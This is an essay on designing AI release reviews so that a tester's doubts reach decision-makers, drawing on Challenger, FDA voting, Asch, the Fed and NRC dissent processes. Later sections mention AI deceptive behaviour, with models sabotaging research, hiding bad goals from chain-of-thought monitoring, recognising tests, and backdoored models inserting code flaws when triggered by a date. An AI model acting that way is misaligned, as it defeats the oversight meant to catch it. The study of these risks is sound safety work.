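A graded form gives each reviewer four choices: approve, approve with conditions, object, or not enough evidence. The last suits the tester because she can give it truthfully without accusing anyone, and she can add that another week of work would settle the matter. The company has to decide beforehand what effect each answer has. If "not enough evidence" doesn't affect the launch date, it is only a polite way to stay silent, and "approve with conditions" is little better if nobody checks the conditions.

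| Rule | If a reviewer does nothing | Cost of silence | Cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence procedure | The release goes ahead with her consent | Very low | High, though she can write and has time to think |
| Open call | The release goes ahead without her formal consent | None | High, and she must speak at once |
| Named sign-off | The release waits | High, because she must sign or explain | High if the others have already signed |
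| Graded form | The release waits, if the company requires every form | High | Lower, because she can report a doubt without opposing the release |

Nobody appears to have compared all four in one experiment, so the table is an inference from how the rules work. It suggests that a required form with graded answers would help the tester most.

### What the Challenger engineers had to prove

A reviewer who states a position still has to persuade someone, and how hard that is depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, documented a case in which the burden shifted from one side to the other in a single evening.

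On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that temperatures at the launch site would fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas leaked past the first seal than on any other flight.

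In a teleconference, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, agreed. NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. One of them, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, testified that someone asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that cold was bad for the joint. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had little other data.

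Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves, and Kilminster went back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

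NASA normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only several days later. Thiokol's engineers could not show that the seals would fail, because damaged seals had held on earlier flights. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that his company had found the temperature data "inconclusive, and therefore they recommended a launch". Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

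The burden of proof can determine whether a model is released. Suppose one company releases a model only if the evidence puts the probability of serious harm below 5%, while another stops a release only if the evidence puts it above 90%. Both make the same decision about a very safe model and about an obviously dangerous one. But if the same evidence puts the probability between 5% and 90%, as with the tester's 40%, the first company waits and the second launches. Most real doubts at a release checkpoint probably fall in that range.

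Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. No rocket would ever fly if engineers had to prove it perfectly safe, and no AI model would ever be released under that standard. But Mulloy's complaint is mainly about timing. If the two sides had agreed on a minimum launch temperature months earlier, nobody would have had to win the argument at ten o'clock the night before. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want the release, provided the company sets the standard of evidence before it announces a date.

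The evening also shows how weak an open call can be. Hardy testified that anyone who wanted to speak was free to, and in a sense he was right. But by the time Reinartz asked his question, Thiokol had given its official answer, so an engineer would have had to contradict his own managers in front of their biggest customer. Boisjoly had already objected as strongly as he could and believed that managers were entitled to decide. He said that he was "never asked nor polled". If the engineers had been polled by name, NASA would presumably have heard at least two objections. William Lucas, the director of NASA's Marshall centre, said he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

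Kilminster, a manager, signed for Thiokol that night on behalf of about ten engineers, and his signature concealed their views. Lucas saw the signed document the next morning and took it to mean that the company had resolved the problem. A sign-off can bring out a concern only if the person who has the concern has to sign.

### Voting in turn or all at once

The best evidence on how to collect positions comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts about drugs and medical devices that are hard to judge. Until 2007, members announced their votes one at a time. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, quote from a 1999 meeting about Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker later withdrew it because of heart risks. The chairman asked a Dr Katona to begin, and Katona admitted having hoped not to go first on such a difficult question.

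On 1 August 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting. Members now vote by pressing buttons, and they explain their votes only after the system has locked them.

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted at the same time. The difference alone doesn't prove that members copied each other, so the researchers built a statistical model of how members vote. In the model, each member has a private impression of the drug, and that impression is wrong about 20% of the time. Some members rely on their impression alone, while others also consider the votes they have just heard.

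About half of the members (48%) took account of earlier votes, but only about 9% of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without hearing the others. Both figures can be true because hearing earlier votes doesn't change the vote of someone who already agrees with them.

Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%). If a company brings in outside experts to review a single model, they may therefore be less independent than it hopes.

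In Newham and Midjord's simulations, committees whose members voted at the same time were more likely to reach the right answer than those whose members voted in turn, especially when each member's information was poor. A reviewer who knows nothing about computer security might still do well to follow the tester, but a well-informed reviewer can persuade the others during the discussion without voting before them.

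Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, with 1,091 votes on drugs and devices. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or from 44.5% to 32.1% after adjustment for differences between the meetings. The paper argues that much of this change began during the discussion, long before anyone voted. A member who expects to hear other people's votes can sit back during the discussion, while one who must vote without hearing them has a reason to ask colleagues what they think.

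To test this, they used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words spoken at each meeting were spread. Discussions ranged more widely after the change. The share of questions that speakers addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. The researchers estimated that wider discussion accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity. Once they allowed for it, the remaining effect of the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

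That estimate is less certain than the fall in unanimity. A controversial drug would lead to both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote under any voting rule, and statistical controls can only partly account for that. Still, the change in discussion may be the most useful result for release reviews, because a rule about the last two minutes of a meeting seems to have affected what people said in the hours before. Under such a rule at a release checkpoint, a colleague might well ask the tester what she had found.

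The drugs' later history also looked better. The table covers drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety notice, counts as a mistake here only if it was added after approval.

| Later outcome | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
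| New boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

The committees did not become noticeably stricter, recommending 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. But drugs approved later have had less time for problems to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for that, the fall in new warnings remained statistically significant and the fall in withdrawals did not. Every committee switched on the same day, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules over the same period. The results held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, but the evidence that the change improved decisions is still weaker than the evidence that it reduced unanimous votes.

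Some of the FDA evidence is hard to explain as members copying those who spoke before them. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* covers meetings of one device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats led them to speak later were more likely to be in the minority, under both voting methods. If copying were the main influence, late speakers should have joined the majority. However, the analysis included only votes on which somebody dissented, so it excluded the unanimous votes in which copying would have been strongest. Another analysis of FDA transcripts, *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, found that deliberation made decisions considerably more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation did not always help.

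The FDA data also bear on the worries that reviewers will hide in a form's middle options and that the wording of a question may shift the burden of proof. Abstentions made up only 2.5% of FDA members' votes, although abstaining conveys less than answering "not enough evidence". Some FDA questions were about whether the maker had adequately shown a product to be safe, and others were about whether the application raised concerns. Votes on favourably worded questions were unanimous somewhat more often, but the difference fell short of statistical significance.

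This evidence doesn't give a voice rate, because nobody recorded what the members privately believed before they voted. It still makes simultaneous answers an easy choice for a release checkpoint, since they take no extra effort and their likely effects are good.

### Openly or in secret

Voting simultaneously stops reviewers from copying each other, but it doesn't hide their answers from the boss. FDA committee members are outside experts with other jobs, whereas six of the eight reviewers work for the company that wants to launch. How much a secret vote would help them depends on whether people conform because they believe the others or because they don't want to stand out.

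Solomon Asch separated these motives in laboratory experiments in the 1950s. A participant sat in a group and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone hardly ever made mistakes, but participants in the group joined the wrong majority about 37% of the time.

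When participants heard the others' answers but wrote down their own, conformity fell by roughly two-thirds. Since they still heard the wrong answers, most of the original effect seems to have come from having to disagree in public. In another variation, when one other person in the group answered correctly, participants gave the majority's wrong answer only about a quarter as often. Conformity also fell when that person gave a different wrong answer from the majority's. This suggests that the first recorded doubt in a release review is especially valuable, because it makes the next one easier to raise.

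Asch's participants were young American men judging lines among strangers, with nothing at stake. Bond and Smith combined 133 later studies of this type in 1996 and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Concern for their careers should make reviewers more likely to conform than Asch's participants, but their expertise and duty to use it should make them less likely to. The size of Asch's effects is therefore a poor guide to conformity in a company, but the finding that private answers and a single ally both reduce conformity seems likely to carry over.

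The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides a natural experiment on openness. Its staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and until late 1993 members believed that the staff then recorded over the tapes, as Hansen, McMahon and Prat explain in LSE's *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed though sterile internal debate*. Under political pressure, including from the Texas congressman Henry Gonzalez, the Fed then began to publish transcripts after a delay. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* puts that delay at six years for significant portions. Researchers therefore have a word-for-word record of what officials said both before and after they learned that others would read it.

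Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members voiced disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, less often after the change, both on the interest rate and on the committee's stated leaning about future rates. In a VoxEU summary of this work, they add that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were frequent before 1993, and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

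Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the same change using software that sorts speech into topics. They expected publicity to affect newer members most, because they had more of a reputation still to build, so they compared them with experienced colleagues before and after 1993. After the change, newer members came better prepared, covering more topics and using more figures when the committee discussed the economy, which the researchers call discipline. They also took less part in the policy debate, which the researchers call conformity. Newer members gained more influence over what others talked about afterwards, so the researchers concluded that discipline was the stronger effect.

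Both studies find less open disagreement, but Hansen and colleagues also find a benefit that Meade and Stasavage did not measure. Whether that benefit outweighs the loss depends on the committee's job. More influence over the topics of conversation does not necessarily lead to better decisions, though an interest-rate committee may gain a good deal from well-prepared speeches. A release checkpoint exists largely to catch problems that only one person has noticed, so I expect losing awkward, half-formed remarks to do more harm there. Both studies cover a single committee under one dominant chairman, and the Fed also changed other parts of its public communication in the same years.

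Meade's earlier work on the transcripts gives another reason for caution about named positions. In discussion, voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals about 30% of the time, but they formally voted against them only about 7.5% of the time. So only about a quarter of the disagreement they voiced reached the official record. Some may have changed their minds, or thought a quarter of a percentage point too little to fight over. Even so, a company that counted only recorded objections could miss most of the doubts people voiced in the same meeting.

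A sensible procedure for the eight reviewers would collect positions twice. Each would send in a written answer before the meeting, and the chair would read all eight aloud without names. The tester would thus report the three odd runs before anyone knew what the group thought, and another uneasy reviewer would learn that she had an ally. After an untranscribed discussion, all eight would submit final, named positions at the same time. If several reviewers moved from "not enough evidence" to "approve" during the meeting, the chair could ask what had changed their minds. Nobody has tested this combination at an AI company, and with only eight people, reviewers might guess who wrote each anonymous answer.

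### Signing without reading

Sign-offs most often fail because people sign as a matter of routine. Kilminster certified Challenger's boosters as ready on 9 January 1986, and he and Mulloy signed a further endorsement on 15 January. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in either document or in the several inches of paper that made up the flight's readiness reviews. NASA had formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of the O-ring seals, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know about the restriction.

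These signers knew about the damage and had come to regard it as acceptable. NASA's project staff no longer classified it as an anomaly, so the system for tracking anomalies never recorded it. Even a senior official who read the papers carefully would not have learned about the damage from them, because they did not mention the seals.

The documents in a release review may be too long for every reviewer to read in full. If the eight reviewers received a report like the 186-page one Anthropic produced in 2026, each would need more than six hours to read it at two minutes a page. Asking each reviewer to approve only the part she tested would make the task possible, though someone would still have to look for problems that none of the parts covers.

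Evidence from surgery suggests that making a procedure compulsory may not reproduce its benefits. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate in eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff adopted a safety checklist that they went through aloud. Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed hospitals to use checklists and nearly all reported doing so. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. But Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, and the study covered only three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist, so the comparison can't establish why the results differed.

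One popular remedy, having people sign a form at the top rather than the bottom, has been discredited. A 2012 paper reported that it made people fill in forms more honestly. The same researchers failed to reproduce the result in a larger study in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data in one of the experiments.

Asking reviewers for a reason has better support. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify a judgement to someone whose opinion they don't know. If they know what the listener wants to hear, they tend to move towards it. It would therefore be better for a reviewer to explain her position to someone with no stake in the launch date than to an executive trying to meet it.

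The company should also require reasons from reviewers who approve. If only objectors have to write a paragraph, approving becomes the quickest way to finish the form, and the rule makes objecting harder than before. An approver could name the test result that most influenced her, or the finding that would have changed her mind. A reviewer who hasn't read the report will find either hard to do.

Asking reviewers for probabilities can reveal disagreements that a yes or no would hide. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, later described asking three NASA engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the shuttle's main engines. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. Lovingood wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000. All four might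 have signed the same certificate. This is one man's account of four people, but it is a good example of comparing written answers that people gave separately.

Requiring numbers can also silence people or weaken their case, as it did Boisjoly's. So a release form should accept a wide range, such as 5% to 50%, or a statement that the evidence doesn't support a number. A decision-maker who sees a range that wide learns that the company doesn't yet understand the problem.

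Over time, a company could check reviewers' probabilities against what happened, which would give reviewers a reason to think before writing. Serious harm is too rare for this to work quickly. Of the 215 drugs whose later history the FDA researchers traced, only 11 left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, and those approvals spanned more than 15 years. Reviewers could instead estimate the chance of something more common, such as having to withdraw or repair a model within 30 days of its release. They would then learn within a few launches whether their estimates were accurate, although skill at predicting ordinary faults may not carry over to predicting disasters.

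## Appointing people to argue against release

Even when a form asks all eight reviewers for a position, the tester still has to criticise her colleagues on her own initiative. A company can instead assign the criticism. It can appoint one of the eight to argue against the launch, ask all of them to imagine that the launch failed and explain why, or give the evidence to a separate team inside or outside the company.

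In the earlier formula, if an appointed critic loses 1 by objecting instead of 5, the threshold falls from 50% to 10%. If the objection's chance of changing the decision then falls from 0.2 to 0.05 because everyone regards it as a performance, the threshold rises to 40%.

### The devil's advocate

The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church, where an official's job was once to argue against proposed saints. In a release review, the chair would appoint an advocate several days before the meeting and give them all the test results. The advocate would write the strongest case they could against the release. The launch team would have to reply in writing, because otherwise it could go ahead without addressing the objections. The decision-maker would read both documents.

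Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis combined laboratory experiments on devil's advocacy. Many compared it with an "expert" approach, in which participants received a recommendation and no criticism of it. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions. Dialectical inquiry, a related method in which the critic also proposes a rival plan, showed no reliable advantage over the expert approach.

These results concern the quality of decisions, mostly in exercises such as business cases and forecasts. In many of the experiments, the researchers supplied the criticism in a prepared document, so nobody had to overcome a fear of speaking. Schwenk's analysis therefore supports giving decision-makers a written case against release, but it can't show that appointing an advocate would have brought out the tester's concern.

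In a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with the process and accepted their decisions more readily. Satisfaction and acceptance matter when reviewers have to work together on the next model.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In one of two studies they published in 2001, some groups contained a person who really disagreed and others had a devil's advocate. There were three kinds of advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to reject it. The sincere dissenter led other group members to think of more and better ideas than any of the advocates did. In the second study, a devil's advocate tended to prompt people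 to think of further support for their original view.

In this experiment, announcing the role seems to have weakened the influence of even the advocate who believed the assigned position. Giving the role to someone with real doubts about a release may therefore not solve the problem. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) similarly found that, among employees and managers, real disagreement within a group did more than devil's advocacy to stop members from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice, although devil's advocacy helped somewhat.

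Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth measured how dissent, once voiced, affects other people's thinking. Neither line of research measured how often people voice their objections.

An advocate could still help the tester by presenting her three odd runs without naming her, but she would have to trust him and tell him about them before the meeting. The other reviewers might also leave all the criticism to him, so he should ask each of them privately what worries them and add the answers to his written case.

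### Explaining a failure that has not happened

In a *premortem*, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the chair asks everyone to assume that the project has failed. For the Thursday launch, she might tell the eight reviewers that it is December and the company has withdrawn the model after serious damage. Each reviewer spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and the chair records them all. The launch team must say which reasons it has already dealt with, which need more work, and who will do that work.

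The tester could now write "it ignored an instruction to stop" without accusing anyone, because everyone has to answer the same question. A reviewer who left the page blank would stand out. The tester also doesn't have to prove that the failure will happen, so she can raise it despite the unspoken rule about having solid data.

Popular accounts often support the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. The researchers asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain, then counted and classified the reasons. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the outcome as certain. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. Klein wrote in Harvard Business Review in 2007 that, according to this research, imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30%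 better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the study did not measure whether the reasons were correct.

The study suggests that telling reviewers the release *has* failed should produce more reasons for failure than asking whether it *might* fail. It does not show that the extra reasons are true or that groups who hear them make better decisions. The participants also invented explanations rather than deciding whether to disclose something awkward about their colleagues' work.

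Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) came closer to a real review. They gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic and assigned them different ways to assess it. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods, including ordinary criticism and listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful when a plan is bad, but reviewers can imagine a disaster for a good model too, so a company should expect more false alarms and treat the problems listed in a premortem as things to check.

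### Critics inside the company

An advocate or a premortem lasts for one meeting, but Anthropic also has a standing team, Alignment Stress-Testing, whose members look for holes in their colleagues' safety work. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader called it a "second line of defense" behind the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. Company policy at the time required internal feedback on each report about a model's capabilities or safeguards, and the team was responsible for that review. The team also deliberately builds models that misbehave, including some that insert security flaws into code when the prompt indicates a later year. This work should help its members recognise when a reassuring test result is weak evidence of safety.

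A permanent critic finds fault routinely, so a single unwelcome report is less likely to get them labeled a troublemaker. But the critic still works for the company and may gradually come to share its assumptions.

Anthropic tried internal and external criticism together in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's stress-testing team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, each saw unpublished evidence and wrote a review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by one of the report's authors, the stress-testing team disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

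### What METR found

METR's reviewers also agreed about the level of risk. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the tests could have missed something. Anthropic argued that its model, Claude Opus 4, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that avoiding any mention of a bad goal might not be a complex task. A model could learn to do this as a kind of instinct during training, and could also learn to recognise a test without writing that down. If so, good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than the report assumed. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or corrupt the data for training later models.

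METR's reviewers began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible, then looked further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunication on this point and helped speed up changes in its practices.

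This is some of the best evidence from an AI company that an outside critic can reveal a problem that colleagues had missed. They could have missed it even if nobody at Anthropic was afraid to speak. Different people may have known different things, and no one had put them together until somebody asked a precise question.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, but some of the remaining issues were new, so the totals don't show how many it resolved. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, but managed to interview only one.

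All this came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched in May 2025. METR's official review began on 20 August. The report was published in October, although not every disagreement with its critics had been settled. The stated reason was that the subject was timely. That was reasonable for a trial run, but going ahead in the same way at a release checkpoint would mean overriding the critics' remaining objections.

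METR was more critical the following year in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR agreed with the claim but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months the public had already spent using the model.

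The report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

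Five of the 16 gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Four changed their answers to "unlikely". Anthropic said they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although the fifth person had never directly answered the question.

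METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it received only summaries of them. It warned that employees may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. The follow-up also put an extra burden on employees who gave worrying answers, since only they had to explain their answers to the company. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16, or a random selection. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option for probabilities below 1% or a space for any percentage.

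### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic now has written rules for external review of its Risk Reports, but they rarely require a review. The company must commission one if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time.

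Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Their success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also must not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, but the trust must approve them.

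Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, with only legally necessary redactions, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers must say where they disagree and why, and whether the company was right to withhold what it did. They may publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This is an improvement on the review of the Opus 4.6 report, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not.

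The timetable is less helpful. The board receives a report only after it has been approved, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may later require this. For now, its rules don't require it to wait for the comments or answer them.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

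An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company for weeks or months, with access to unreleased models and the staff who build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies then negotiated with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports.

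By mid-October, six METR employees were working as evaluators at Anthropic, with desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive.

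Anthropic's choice of Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first named evaluator also raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. Accenture has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic, but it could still lose business by annoying it. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators it has not worked with before.

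OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

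In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make similar criticisms.

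Under Apollo's terms, if the tester told Apollo about her three odd runs, Apollo could not publish what it learned from her unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Her concern would be more likely to reach the public if Apollo could find the same three runs in the test records. She may also be reluctant to talk to outsiders at all.

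Neither company has announced that its embedded evaluators can delay a release. They can investigate, advise and publish, and the prospect of an embarrassing report may persuade a company to wait. But the companies choose the evaluators and largely control what they see, and without common rules evaluators negotiate from a weak position, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). OpenAI and Transluce plan a second project in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions. This would bring an outside critic closer to those decisions but would not give it a vote.

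A company could decide in advance how an outsider's finding would affect its schedule. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider this for reviews of whether a company has followed its own safety rules. A breach delays nothing in their minimal version, but in the two more demanding versions the company must comply in key areas before it can take certain actions. These versions deal with broken rules, which are easier to establish than a doubtful judgement about risk. The company could require the launch team to explain the tester's three runs to the evaluator in writing before Thursday, and postpone the launch if the team had no explanation.

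## Escalation paths that carry an objection upward

Suppose the tester chose "not enough evidence" on Monday's form, described her three odd runs and asked for another week. The launch manager read the form, decided that her test software was probably at fault, and kept the Thursday date. She can accept his decision or go over his head. To go over his head, she has to work out whom to approach and break the unspoken rule against raising a problem in front of the boss's superiors.

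An escalation path establishes in advance where an employee can take her objection. The objection then reaches someone who may care less about the launch date, and following a company procedure looks less rebellious than sending a director an unexpected email.

### What a path has to settle

The designers of a path have six things to decide.

1. What starts it. The tester might have to file a request, or her objection might move up by itself once the launch manager rejects it.
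2. Who receives the objection.
3. Whether the release waits for an answer.
4. How soon the recipient must answer in writing.
5. Where the tester can appeal if the answer doesn't satisfy her.
6. Where the company keeps the objection, the answer and the decision, so that someone can find them later.

The third and fourth depend on each other. With the launch three days away, an answer within five working days will come too late unless the release waits.

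What triggers escalation may affect whether people stay silent more than any other part of the path. Suppose an objection has to pass three levels to reach the board, nobody resolves it on the way, and at each level the tester has a 60% chance of deciding to press on. The chance that it reaches the board is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. If unresolved objections move up automatically, she decides only once and the chance is 60%. Nobody can accuse her of going over the manager's head, either. But automatic escalation sends more weak objections to busy people, and a reviewer with a small doubt may leave it off the form if she knows the board will read it.

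### Two routes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants, gives its staff two formal routes for disagreement.

The NRC's *non-concurrence process* covers documents still under review. An employee who helps to write or review one can refuse to concur and give her reasons on a form. She can ask for a response and attach the form to the document as it moves up for approval. The official who signs the document can therefore read the objection before signing, whereas Anthropic's board receives internal criticism of a Risk Report after the decision.

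A *Differing Professional Opinion* (DPO) challenges a position that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has already adopted. A three-person panel examines it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), the panelists ideally have expertise in the subject and come from outside the employee's chain of command. A colleague can represent an employee who wants to stay anonymous, and the employee can appeal the decision. An older NRC directive set a limit of 120 days, with extensions for complex cases. Under that directive, the agency's commissioners were also to act, where appropriate, on any DPO that seemed to involve an immediate danger or bore directly on a decision before them.

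The agency's position generally stands while the panel works. In 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a DPO arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. In 2014 the NRC rejected the DPO and then his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout.

Employees sometimes file differing professional opinions (DPOs) to ask for less regulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case in which an NRC employee argued that inspectors had cited the Cooper plant in Nebraska for breaking five requirements that did not exist, and the panel agreed.

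Staff seldom use either route. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to file one. The agency found that encouraging, but 15% of its roughly 3,800 employees at the time was more than 500 people, compared with two or three DPOs a year, though nobody knows how many of the 500 had something to report.

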